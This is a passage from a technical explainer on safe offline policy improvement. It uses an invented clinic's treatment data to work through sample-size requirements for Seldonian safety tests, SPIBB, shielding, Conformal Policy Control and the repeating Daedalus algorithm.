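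SNPL's noise may explain both its success and its failure. With 12,000 records and exact bounds, the paper's formulas imply noise with an average size of about 15 on the threshold and 29 on each policy's score. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so two policies' average outcomes can differ by at most 1. Noise that large would make SNPL's choice of ten policies almost random. Most of its advantage over Bonferroni would then come from correcting for ten policies instead of 2,949. A random choice works well if most of the listed policies are safe and badly if few are. The clinic might do just as well by picking ten policies at random before it looks at the data, but Cho and colleagues did not test this.

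SNPL requires that the probability of each logged action be known and that every patient had at least some minimum chance of receiving each treatment. It also requires a finite list of policies drawn up without using the test records. In the text-message trial, Cho and colleagues used nearly all of the company's roughly 1.2 million records to build this list. They held back 13,000 records, roughly 1%, which SNPL used for both selection and testing.

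## Work out how much safety data a change needs

Before it runs a safety test, the clinic can estimate how many records a safe candidate needs to pass. The number depends on the candidate's margin, the noise in the scores and how often the clinic wants a safe policy to pass. The figures below are calculated from the clinic's invented rates, not taken from a study.

### Derive the number of records

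Suppose the candidate is safe with a margin of m, so its true g is −m. If single scores have standard deviation s, the average of n scores has standard deviation s/√n. Under the normal approximation, the safety test adds z₁ × s/√n to the average, where z₁ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The candidate passes if the total is at most zero. Since the average varies around −m, this happens with probability

Φ( m√n / s − z₁ )

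where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let z₂ be the value at which Φ equals the pass rate the clinic wants: 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. Setting the expression in brackets equal to z₂ and solving for n gives

n ≈ ( (z₁ + z₂) × s / m )²

For "always B", s is 0.454 and m is 0.032, so the formula gives 545 records for a 50% pass rate, 1,245 for 80% and 1,725 for 90%. The t bound also gave 545 earlier, under the assumption that the sample matched the true rates. A clinic that planned for 545 records would have roughly even odds of getting NSF, even though the treatment is both safer and better.

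In a report on a method, the pass rate deserves as much attention as δ. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports both a mistake rate, the probability of returning a policy worse than the old one, and an improvement rate, the probability of returning a better one. Its algorithm keeps the old policy for people for whom the better choice is unclear, then runs a held-out safety test.

Because the formula squares s/m, halving the margin quadruples the data needed. A small margin can make it impractical to collect enough data for a policy to pass. In their text-message trial, Cho and colleagues divided each policy's estimated distance from its limit by the estimate's standard error. With 13,000 records, the lowest-scoring policy had a ratio of about 0.008. At their δ of 0.1, a single policy needs a ratio of 1.28 for a 50% chance of passing, so the lowest-scoring policy would need more than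 300 million records.

Dividing δ by 50 takes less extra data than halving the margin. For an 80% pass rate, "always B" needs 1,245 records at δ = 0.05, about 2,020 at 0.01 and about 3,110 at 0.001, so the strictest of these levels needs 2.5 times as much data as the loosest. When δ is small, n grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/δ. A clinic that is short of data will therefore gain little by relaxing δ, but it may gain a lot from a slightly larger tolerance.

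### See how large a change the data allow

The clinic can also test a mixture of the old policy and "always B". With a weight of α on "always B", patients receive B with probability 0.1 + 0.9α. Every difference score is then α times what it was for "always B". The standard deviation becomes 0.454α and the margin becomes 0.005 + 0.027α, where 0.005 is the tolerance. If the sample matches the true rates, the mixture passes when

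1.645 × 0.454α / √n ≤ 0.005 + 0.027α

The table gives the largest α that satisfies this condition, and the largest that would pass with the empirical Bernstein bound.

| Records | Largest α, normal approximation | Chance of B under that policy | Bleeds on B expected in the records | Largest α, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 16% | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 27% | 0.4 | 0.010 |
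| 400 | 0.48 | 53% | 0.8 | 0.020 |
| 545 | 1 | 100% | 1.1 | 0.027 |

All of these mixtures are safe, so with fewer than 545 records the constraint limits the clinic's move to B only because there is too little evidence. The first 400 records permit only about half of the move, but the next 145 permit the rest.

The tolerance allows small changes to pass. A small α shrinks the noise almost to nothing, while the margin never falls below 0.005. With a tolerance of zero, the margin would be 0.027α, so α would cancel from both sides of the condition and every mixture would need about 766 records. With 700, the clinic could not expect even a tiny move towards B to pass.

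*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It uses the same difference scores as the clinic and measures evidence by the z-score, the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. Starting from the old policy, it considers increasingly large improvements and chooses the policy with the least noise for each. The expected z-score stays constant until some patient's probability of receiving a treatment reaches 0 or 1. After that, larger improvements come with weaker evidence.

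They also derive the best expected z-score that any policy can reach with two treatments:

best z = √( Σ effectᵢ² / varianceᵢ )

The sum is over the patients in the test data. For each patient, the effect is the difference between the two treatments' average outcomes, and the variance is the variance of the importance-weighted estimate of that effect. If the clinic's patients all have the same risks, each adds about 0.0035 to the sum, and 766 of them bring the z-score to 1.645. No other policy could do better with this estimator and zero tolerance.

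When patients differ, a policy that changes treatment for only some of them can need much less data. In the earlier case, one patient in ten has weak kidneys, and B causes bleeding in 11% of those patients but only 1% of the others. B's overall rate is still 2%, so "always B" still needs 545 records. If the clinic moves only the patients with healthy kidneys to B, the margin rises from 0.032 to 0.037 and the standard deviation falls from 0.454 to 0.335, so the formula gives 217 records. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin show that adding patients with very variable outcomes can even weaken the evidence for the policy with the highest expected outcome, because that policy changes their treatment too. A policy chosen for its z-score mostly keeps those patients on their current treatment.

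The normal-approximation figures are all optimistic, as the expected numbers of bleeds suggest. In about nine out of ten sets of 50 records, nobody will have bled on B. If two patients bled on A and none on B, an α of up to 0.72 would pass the t test, more than ten times the figure in the table. This weakness makes the t test unsafe for rare harms. The empirical Bernstein column shows how little the clinic could change if it wanted a guarantee that avoids it.

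### Add the other costs

A real plan needs enough safety data for more than a single test of a single policy. The table starts with a plan that gives "always B" an even chance of passing, then changes that plan as described.

| Plan | Records |
|---|---|
| Even chance of passing, δ = 0.05, policy fixed in advance | 545 |
| A fifth of the data goes to the search | 681 |
| Tolerance of zero | 766 |
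| Two constraints, each at δ/2 | 774 |
| δ = 0.01 | 1,090 |
| 80% chance of passing | 1,245 |
| Margin of 0.016 instead of 0.032 | 2,180 |
| 80% chance on each of two constraints at δ/2, with a fifth for the search | 1,976 |

The rows with two constraints assume that both have the same margin and noise. If they don't, the constraint with the smaller ratio of margin to noise determines how much data is needed. A second constraint increases the data needed because δ is divided and because the candidate has to pass both tests. If the two results were independent, an 80% chance of passing each test would give a 64% chance of passing both. To pass both 80% of the time, the candidate would need about an 89% chance on each, which takes roughly 2,080 safety records, compared with 1,245 for a single constraint.

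The number of records needed grows slowly as δ is divided among more constraints. With ten constraints, each tested at δ/10, about 1,340 records give an even chance of passing each test. The greater danger is that one of the ten has a tiny margin.

The clinic can reduce the extra data the search requires by choosing the split well, but the fraction doesn't have to be perfect. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) found in simulations that the chance of detecting an effect varied considerably with the fraction used for selection, although a range of fractions came close to the best. Those simulations involved choosing among several outcomes to test, not among policies. For the clinic, giving half the data to the search would raise the number of records needed from 545 to 1,090, so the larger search would have to find a considerably better candidate to justify the extra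 records.

### Check whether the old policy would pass

Under an absolute constraint, even the policy already in use can fail the safety test. Suppose the clinic replaces its relative constraint with a fixed limit of 5 bleeds per 100 patients, or 0.05. The old policy's true rate is 0.047, so it is safe by a margin of only 0.003. The scores are now 1 for a bleed and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The formula gives about 13,500 records for an even chance of passing and 30,800 for an 80% chance. With 1,000 records, the old policy would pass only about 12% of the time.

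Under the same limit, the clinic could find "Always B", which it has never followed, easier to certify than the policy that produced all of its data. The importance-weighted scores for "Always B" are twice as noisy, but its margin is ten times as large, so it needs only about 600 records for an even chance of being certified.

A relative constraint avoids this problem because each of the old policy's difference scores is exactly zero. There is no noise to allow for, so the old policy passes with any tolerance of zero or more.

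A clinic with a fixed limit should therefore also use the candidate data to predict the old policy's result. If the old policy would probably fail too, an NSF for the candidate is not evidence that the old policy is safer. Moving the candidate closer to the old policy may not help, because the mixture's margin then approaches the old policy's small margin. The clinic may have to collect far more records or reconsider the limit.

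### Separate wasted data from unavoidable data

A safety test can need more data because its method is crude. Thomas and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2015. Conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm, comes with a proof that each new policy improves on the last, although its inventors meant the proof as analysis and not as a practical guarantee. On a small gridworld, the algorithm needed more histories to make a single change than Thomas and colleagues included in their plots.

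A better estimator would barely reduce the number of records the clinic needs, as the earlier comparison of estimators suggested. Estimating each treatment's bleeding rate separately would only lower it from 545 to 532.

Research on the smallest possible worst-case error supports this. For bandits with a fixed set of actions, *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) derives a limit that no estimator can beat and shows that ordinary importance sampling has an extra factor above it. A better estimator can sometimes remove that factor. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves its limits using rewards that are either zero or the maximum, which have the same all-or-nothing form as the clinic's bleeding records. In contextual bandits, there may be less to gain. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) shows that, in typical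 cases, the smallest worst-case squared error is proportional to

(1/n) × E[ w² (σ² + R²) ]

where w is the importance weight, σ is the noise in the outcome and R is the largest expected reward. Ordinary importance sampling and doubly robust estimation both already achieve this rate. A good model can still reduce the error on a particular problem, but the clinic can't count on having one.

The choice of confidence bound matters more, but there is a limit to what it can save. To approve "always B", a valid test has to distinguish the clinic's world from every world in which "always B" is unsafe. The hardest one to rule out has bleeding rates of about 4.7% on A and 5.2% on B, so that "always B" just exceeds the tolerance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence an average record provides against that alternative. Here it is only about 0.00147. If a test has error rate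 δ and approves the policy with probability p, then

n ≥ [ p ln(p/δ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − δ)) ] / KL

For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 1,300 records. The normal approximation gives 1,245, but no valid test can achieve the same pass rate with that few.

Even 1,300 is too low. Suppose the clinic knew A's bleeding rate exactly and had only to show that B's was low enough. The best valid test would count bleeds on B and would need about 180 patients on B, or 1,800 records, for an 80% chance of passing. The clinic's pair of exact bounds, one for each treatment, would need roughly 3,600 records. A better statistical method could therefore save at most about half of those records.

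Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same reasoning to sequences of decisions. They ask how many observations a test needs to decide whether a policy's value is above or below a threshold, when the tester can try any action in any state in fixed proportions. As the allowed error probability δ becomes small, the expected number of observations is at least ln(1/δ) divided by the divergence from the nearest decision process in which the policy's value is on the other side of the threshold. Their framework excludes policies whose value is exactly at the threshold, where there is no margin to detect.

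Finding the nearest such world is hard when actions affect later states. Ariu and colleagues give an example with three states and two possible sets of transition probabilities. The policy's value is about 0.87 above the threshold under one set and 0.13 above it under the other, but about 0.15 below it under their average. A tester therefore can't assume that the policy stays above the threshold in every world between two where it does. Their algorithm handles this difficulty and matches the lower limit as δ approaches zero, but it needs to choose which state and action to observe, which a clinic with only old records can't do.

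The need for more data as effects get smaller is also unavoidable when the algorithm has to find a policy and not just test one. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, consider k types of patient and two treatments, with n records for each combination of type and treatment. An improving policy must do better than giving everyone the same treatment, whichever treatment that is. To find one, their algorithm needs at most

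8σ² ln(2k/δ) / τ²

records per combination, and no valid algorithm can succeed throughout the same class of problems with fewer than

σ² ln(1/(6δ)) / 2τ²

Here τ is the smallest effect the algorithm must be able to detect and σ is the largest standard deviation. The δ in these formulas limits both the chance of a wrong answer and the chance of giving no answer. With ten types and δ = 0.05, the first number is about 80 times the second, so much better algorithms may be possible. But both formulas have τ² in the denominator, so halving τ still quadruples the data needed. These results assume normally distributed outcomes with known standard deviations, which makes the problem easier than the clinic's.

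### Tell an unsafe candidate from an untested one

Bastani, Bastani and Chen give their algorithm separate outputs for "not confident" and "confident that no improving policy exists". A Seldonian algorithm returns NSF in either case. The clinic can recover part of the distinction by computing a lower confidence bound on g as well as the upper one:

- If the upper bound is at most zero, the candidate passes.
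- If the lower bound is above zero, the data show that the candidate is unsafe.
- If zero lies between the bounds, the data have not settled the question.

The table applies this to four possible sets of 1,000 records. In each set, 45 of the 900 patients on A bled, and only the number of bleeds among the 100 patients on B differs. As in the earlier calculation, the bounds combine exact bounds on the two treatments' rates, so the chances of a false "safe" and a false "unsafe" are each at most 5%.

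| Bleeds on B | Estimate of g | Bounds on g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.065 to −0.005 | Safe |
| 2 | −0.032 | −0.063 to 0.025 | Not settled |
| 8 | 0.022 | −0.033 to 0.098 | Not settled |
| 15 | 0.085 | 0.013 to 0.174 | Unsafe |

The ordinary safety test would return NSF for the last three. With 15 bleeds, the clinic should drop "always B" or decide whether it can accept more harm, because further records would probably confirm the result. With two bleeds, the treatment looks promising, but the clinic has too little evidence. With eight, the estimate is above the limit, but the data are compatible with a safe policy. The clinic might reasonably stop there too, as long as it does not record B as proven harmful.

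If the question is unsettled, the clinic can use the sample-size formula to decide whether collecting more data is realistic. It should enter the smallest margin that would make the change worthwhile, rather than the estimated margin, because a single event can change the estimate a great deal. A third bleed among the 100 patients on B would reduce the estimated margin from 0.032 to 0.023 and raise the required sample size from 545 to about 1,470. If collecting enough data for the smallest worthwhile margin would take ten years of records, the clinic needs a different constraint or a different way of collecting data.

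The clinic should also check whether a better search could have found a policy that passes. It can use the candidate data to estimate the highest z-score any policy could reach in the safety test. If this is well below 1.645 and the tolerance is zero, no policy was likely to pass. If it is far above 1.645, the search may have chosen a poor candidate, or a good candidate may have failed by chance. With a positive tolerance, the clinic has to calculate the ratio of margin to standard error for particular policies, because the tolerance makes it easier for small changes to pass. The estimate relies on a model of the outcomes, so it can guide the next step but cannot replace the safety test.

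A verdict of "unsafe" applies only to the candidate policy, so another policy may still be safe. Showing that no better policy exists is harder. In the setting of Bastani, Bastani and Chen, the guarantee for that conclusion holds only if the same treatment is clearly better for every type of patient. A single type with no clear effect can leave the question unresolved.

Showing that a better policy exists can be easier than finding it. The same paper describes a test that pools weak evidence from many types of patient. In one constructed family of problems with enough types, a single record per combination suffices to show that a better policy exists, but any algorithm that assigns treatment in order of the estimated effects needs more records to find one. The proven requirement grows more slowly than the sixteenth root of the number of types, so going from one type to a million would multiply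 it by less than 2.4. The result leaves open whether an algorithm that assigns treatment differently could find a better policy with fewer records. For a clinic, a positive test would be a reason to collect more data, but it would not identify which patients should change treatment.

If the clinic designs a new candidate after running these checks on its safety data, it needs fresh safety data to test it.

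## Limit the change to what the data support

Data may support part of a change even when they can't support all of it. The mixtures in the previous section slightly raise every patient's chance of getting treatment B. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) changes the policy only in situations where the old policy produced plenty of data. Conformal Policy Control limits how far the new policy can move from the old one in any situation. Neither SPIBB nor Conformal Policy Control ends with a Seldonian safety test, and each has a different guarantee.

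### Keep the old policy where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, designed SPIBB for problems with a limited number of states, such as a clinic that sorts its inpatients by condition and chooses a dose for each of them every morning. The algorithm counts how often each action occurs in each state in the logged data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action in that state exactly as often as the old policy does. The rest of the probability can move freely:

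1. Use the logged data to estimate how each action in each state affects the reward and the next state.
2. Estimate the return of each action in each state under the current policy.
3. In each state, copy the old policy's probabilities for the rarely tried actions. Give all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

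The table applies this to invented records from the clinic, with a threshold of 10. The last column shows a looser version of SPIBB that can lower but not raise the probability of a rarely tried action.

| State | Dose | Old probability | Count | Estimated return | SPIBB | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Low | 0.6 | 48 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable | Medium | 0.3 | 24 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
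| Stable | High | 0.1 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weak kidneys | Low | 0.8 | 32 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Weak kidneys | Medium | 0.15 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Weak kidneys | High | 0.05 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Severe pain | Low | 0.125 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Severe pain | Medium | 0.5 | 8 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Severe pain | High | 0.375 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

An unrestricted search would give every stable patient the high dose based on eight records. SPIBB keeps 10% of stable patients on the high dose and moves the rest to the medium dose. It changes nothing for patients with weak kidneys, because only the low dose has enough records and there is no other dose to which SPIBB can shift probability. The looser version stops giving those patients the medium and high doses because both looked worse in a few records.

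Laroche and colleagues tested both versions on a 5-by-5 grid in which moves sometimes go in an unintended direction. They generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each, and recorded the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. The old policy's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which relies on its estimates however few data support them, beat the old policy on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared in a dataset only once or twice, so one lucky outcome could make them look excellent. SPIBB matched or beat the old policy's return even in the worst 1% of runs, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only ten histories.

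SPIBB's benefit depended on how good the old policy was. On randomly generated problems with 50 states and a nearly optimal old policy, SPIBB was the only method that never performed worse than the old policy in the worst runs. When the old policy was poor, almost any change was an improvement, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. The looser version of SPIBB was safer and usually did better than the strict one, although it has no guarantee. The strict version did slightly better when the data came from a policy that chose actions at random.

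Laroche and colleagues also adapted SPIBB to neural networks and tested it on a simulated helicopter. The helicopter never visits exactly the same state twice, so they counted similar states as partial matches. Over 300 runs, a standard network trained on the logged data did worse than the old policy. With a threshold of 8 or more, SPIBB improved both the average result and the average of the worst 10% of runs.

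"Safe" has a narrower meaning here than in a Seldonian constraint. SPIBB protects the return, so in the table it triples stable patients' chance of a medium dose without checking for bleeding, unless the reward already accounts for bleeding. Ten observations also provide little evidence about rare harms. Satija and colleagues (2021) extended SPIBB to limit expected costs as well as protect the return.

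### The threshold in theory and in practice

For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the old policy's, where

ζ = 4V / (1 − γ) × √( 2 ln( 2SA × 2^S / δ ) / N ) − estimated improvement

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return, and γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current step's. The estimated improvement is the new policy's gain over the old one, according to the model fitted to the data. A higher threshold N strengthens the guarantee but limits how much the algorithm can change the policy.

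In practice, researchers set N far too low for this guarantee to rule anything out. Laroche and colleagues used values such as 5, 10 and 20, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses 10 as the best compromise. With N = 10 on the 25-state grid, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 181, but no return on that grid can exceed 1.

In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) calculated the threshold for a problem with 100 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, allowing a loss of at most 0.1. Without the estimated improvement, the formula above then requires about 100 million records of an action in a state before SPIBB may change how often it takes that action there.

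Much of this number comes from the term 2^S. The proof has to cover every set of states that an action might lead to, and S states form 2^S sets. Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this term by splitting each move into yes-or-no steps, first checking whether the patient moved to state 1, then, if not, whether the patient moved to state 2, and so on. The logarithm then contains 8S²A² instead of 2SA × 2^S, and the requirement falls to about 21 million. A tighter interval for yes-or-no outcomes lowers the requirement further, but it is still above 10 million.

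The chain of questions appears only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change. Wienhöft and colleagues therefore tested SPIBB with lower thresholds that give the same ζ as the usual ones. On the grid, SPIBB with their lowest threshold began to improve on the old policy with about half as much data. They acknowledge that thresholds with a useful guarantee are still infeasible.

The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds comes from experiments. A clinic that wants a guarantee could run SPIBB on the candidate data to get a candidate policy, then give that policy an ordinary safety test for bleeding on the safety data.

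### Add a shield against unsafe states

SPIBB falls back on the old policy even when the old policy takes dangerous actions. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine it with a shield, a filter that blocks actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Shields usually require an accurate model of the environment, but this one uses logged data. The user has to say which states are unsafe and which are targets to reach. The user must also know which moves between states are possible, though not how probable they are. The method then works as follows:

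1. Put an interval around the estimated probability of each possible move. Its half-width is √( ln(2/δ′) / 2n ), where n is the number of records of that action in that state and δ′ is the total error allowance divided by the number of possible moves.
2. For each action, compute the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. Assume the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible choices afterwards.
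3. Block the action unless this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk the user will accept.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the old policy and share their probability equally among the allowed ones.
5. Run SPIBB with this shielded policy in place of the old one, and keep the probability of every blocked action at zero.

The guarantee holds at a confidence level the user sets, which was 90% in the experiments. After any allowed action, some way of continuing has at most a θ chance of failure. But the policy might not continue that way, so its total risk can be much higher than θ. Suppose one action always reaches the target, while another leads to disaster 10% of the time and otherwise returns to the same state. With θ = 0.2 and accurate estimates, the shield allows both, because the policy could still take the safe action next. A policy that keeps taking the risky action has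 a 65% chance of disaster within ten steps. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield disregards past risk, which makes the calculation tractable.

They compared SPIBB with and without the shield on four simulated tasks, running each experiment 1,000 times:

| Task | Danger | States | SPIBB threshold | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | Traps | 50 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | Going over a waterfall | 26 | 7 | 0.2 |
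| Frozen Lake | Holes in the ice | 64 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Simplified Pacman | Two moving ghosts | 117,649 | 3 | 0.01 |

The shielded version did better than the unshielded one on small datasets, and the difference mostly disappeared with larger ones. In Pacman, the average of its worst ten runs was better than the unshielded version's overall average at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, a negative return meant that the policy sometimes fell into a hole, and the shielded version almost never produced such a policy. With little data, it often avoided the holes without reaching the goal. On the random problems, its average return started slightly below zero because many actions carried some risk of a trap.

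The guarantee probably explains little of the improvement on small datasets. Frozen Lake has roughly 770 possible moves, so an action with three records gets an interval with a half-width of about 1.27, which covers every probability from 0 to 1. Reducing the half-width to 0.1 would take about 480 records of that action in that state. When no action in a state meets the limit, the program allows the one that comes closest and any that come nearly as close, and the guarantee no longer applies. This rule and the map of possible moves, which ordinary SPIBB doesn't use, may account for most of the benefit.

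More data can also make the shielded old policy worse. As the intervals narrow, more actions meet the limit, including some that the shield had rightly blocked. Galesloot and colleagues kept θ fixed at a value that suited small datasets and found it hard to choose one that worked for every dataset size.

### Cap the departure from the old policy

Counting records doesn't work for a language model, which may never see the same question or give the same answer twice. *Conformal Policy Control* uses the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. It requires an old policy whose average harm is at most α, a limit the user sets, and a new policy from any training method. It then combines them:

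capped(a) ∝ min( new(a), β × old(a) )

For each action, the method takes the smaller of the two numbers, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A very small β gives the old policy, and a large β gives the new policy.

Suppose the clinic's old policy gives treatment B with probability 0.1 and the new policy gives it with probability 0.9. With β = 1, the smaller of the old and new probabilities is 0.1 for both treatments, so after rescaling, the capped policy gives each with probability 0.5. B is then five times as likely as under the old policy, so β does not directly limit the ratio of the final probability to the old one.

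The clinic chooses β using calibration data, which are records from the old policy that it did not use to train the new one. For each β, every record gets an importance weight w for the capped policy. The clinic then checks whether

( Σ w × harm + w_max × worst harm ) / ( Σ w + w_max ) ≤ α

where w_max is the largest possible weight. The added term represents the next patient, whose outcome nobody knows yet, by assuming the worst outcome and the largest weight.

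The search begins with the smallest β and raises it in steps. It stops at the first failure and uses the last value that passed. If even the smallest value fails, the old policy stays in place. An earlier technique, conformal risk control, searches from the aggressive end, which works only if the average loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. A policy's harm can rise and fall as β changes, so searching from that end would not be reliable here.

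The table shows what the clinic would do with α = 0.06 and 1,000 records. Of the 900 patients on A, 45 bled, and only the number of bleeds among the 100 patients on B varies.

| Bleeds on B | Largest β that passes | Patients who would get B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 or more | 90% |
| 5 | 9 or more | 90% |
| 6 | 1.06 | 51% |
| 8 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 15 | None | 10% (old policy) |

The clinic can sample from the capped policy by rejection sampling. It draws a treatment from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β × old / new), drawing again after each rejection. With β = 0.34, it always accepts A and accepts B about 4% of the time, so it needs between seven and eight draws per patient on average. When β is small, it is faster to draw from the old policy and accept with probability min(1, new / (β × old)), which takes between two and three draws on average here. Neither method requires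 the rescaling factor, which would be impossible to compute for a language model because it involves every possible answer. The user can also change α without retraining the model.

The theorem says that average harm is at most

α + max( α, worst harm − α ) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record is replaced. This extra amount could matter when harm is rare. In the table, a sixth bleed on B cuts β from at least 9 to about 1. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These are too expensive to compute after several rounds of changes, so the experiments used approximations.

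### Results on medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The medical experiment tested a related method that adjusts a filter rather than a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and its answers were divided into individual claims and checked against reference answers. The filter removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Across 25 random splits of the data, the method kept this share at or below every target. It retained at least as many true claims as the other methods, and often many more. One of the other methods, Learn Then Test, was more cautious because it offers a high-probability guarantee.

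In active learning, a program chooses which examples to learn from next. Conformal Policy Control tested this on datasets about robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use, with some examples marked off limits by an artificial rule. The examples the program was most uncertain about tended to be the forbidden ones. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the program's prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without the cap, perhaps because the program wasted fewer choices on forbidden examples.

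The biomolecular experiment used an artificial test function that imitates the difficulty of designing molecules, instead of making or testing real ones. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a sequence was invalid if it broke the test's rules. Without a cap, more than 80% of the model's proposals were invalid after repeated training for higher scores. The cap held the share of invalid proposals to the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better scores than no cap. An invalid proposal here only wastes an evaluation, so the result is weak evidence about settings where each failure hurts someone.

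Another experiment compared the method with a standard constrained optimiser on a synthetic two-dimensional problem. With α = 0.4, the capped version stayed well below the limit at all three settings of the optimiser, while the uncapped version exceeded it. The capped version also scored about as well or better.

### Compare average harm with the chance of an unsafe policy

With only two bleeds on B, Conformal Policy Control would let the clinic give B to 90% of patients. A Seldonian test with a tolerance of 0.005 and the exact bounds from the previous section would return NSF for the same policy and records. Conformal Policy Control limits harm averaged over all the calibration datasets the clinic might have drawn, so datasets that lead to very safe policies can offset others that lead to harmful ones. A Seldonian test instead limits how often a dataset leads to an unsafe policy, however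 harmful that policy is.

Suppose both guarantees limit the bleeding rate to 0.05, and δ is also 0.05. The table shows two invented systems, each of which meets one guarantee and breaks the other.

| System | Policies it returns | Average rate | Chance of an unsafe policy | Guarantee met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often slightly unsafe | Rate of 0.04 from 80% of datasets, 0.09 from 20% | 0.050 | 20% | Average harm only |
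| Rarely very unsafe | Rate of 0.045 from 96% of datasets, 0.30 from 4% | 0.055 | 4% | Seldonian only |

A user can derive either guarantee from the other, at a price. If a Seldonian test fails with probability δ and the worst possible harm is 1, average harm is at most

(1 − δ) × limit + δ

as long as the old policy also meets the limit. With both numbers at 0.05, this gives 0.0975. If the old policy's rate is 0.047, the clinic could bring the average below 0.05 by setting the limit to 0.047 and δ to 0.003, but it would need more data.

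Turning a bound on the average rate into a high-probability bound is harder. By Markov's inequality, if the average rate is at most α, the chance of a rate above 0.05 is at most α / 0.05. To bring that bound down to 5%, α would have to be 0.0025. Conformal Policy Control could not be used at that level, because it requires the old policy to meet α too.

Both guarantees also average over patients, so harm can still concentrate in a small group. Conformal Policy Control uses the same β for everyone, including groups with few records. SPIBB applies its threshold to each state separately, but its guarantee covers the return, not a limit on harm.

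A limit on average harm suits a system that recalibrates many times, such as a laboratory that tests successive batches of sequences, because its good and bad rounds offset each other. A clinic that adopts one policy from one dataset gets no benefit from the safer policies that other datasets would have produced. The clinic can still use the cap if it chooses β from the candidate data and then runs an ordinary Seldonian safety test on the capped policy.

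## Repeat the test as new data arrive

The clinic can explore safely by deploying the policy that passed its test and using the new records to test a bolder one. Suppose it has shown that giving treatment B to 20% of patients is safe, but cannot yet show this for "always B". Deploying the 20% policy doubles the number of patients on B and halves the largest importance weight, so the next test of "always B" has better evidence.

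The table shows how many records "always B" would need to pass the test at δ = 0.05 if the clinic collected them all under a single policy. The figures again assume that the records match the clinic's invented rates. The test still compares harm with the original policy's, so the limit cannot rise from round to round.

| Chance of B while collecting data | Bleeds on B per 1,000 records | Records needed, empirical Bernstein | Records needed, best fixed bet |
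|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5,570 | 2,130 |
| 20% | 4 | 3,270 | 1,160 |
| 50% | 10 | 2,350 | 650 |

### How Daedalus works

In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues turned their batch algorithm into a repeating one called Daedalus, after the father in Greek myth who urged Icarus to be careful. Daedalus protects the return, with a floor that stays fixed at an estimate of the first policy's return. It works as follows:

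1. Start a list of approved policies that contains only the old policy.
2. Run the approved policy with the highest estimated return for a set number of histories.
3. Add a fifth of the new histories to the candidate data and the rest to the safety data.
4. Use the candidate data to choose one candidate policy, and test it on the safety data.
5. If the candidate passes and has a higher estimated return than every approved policy, add it to the list and empty the safety data. Otherwise, keep the safety data.
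6. Go back to step 2.

The candidate data keep growing throughout. The safety data grow only until the algorithm approves a new policy, then start again from nothing.

A variant, Daedalus2, never empties its set of safety data. It also uses them, along with the candidate data, to decide which approved policy to run. Each test has more data than the last, but the test is no longer independent of the choice of candidate. Suppose that, by luck, nobody on B bled in the clinic's first set of safety data. A policy that gives B to more patients passes the test, and the clinic deploys it. The clinic uses the records from that policy to choose the next candidate, then tests that candidate partly on the first set of safety data.

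Thomas argues this effect is probably small, because the old safety data influence the next candidate mainly through a single yes-or-no result. He expects the exact bound's conservatism to far outweigh it. His argument is less reassuring for rare harms and approximate bounds, since a pass may mean that the safety data happened to be favorable. With an exact bound, Daedalus2 keeps its full guarantee for each test until the policy first changes.

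### Results on three problems

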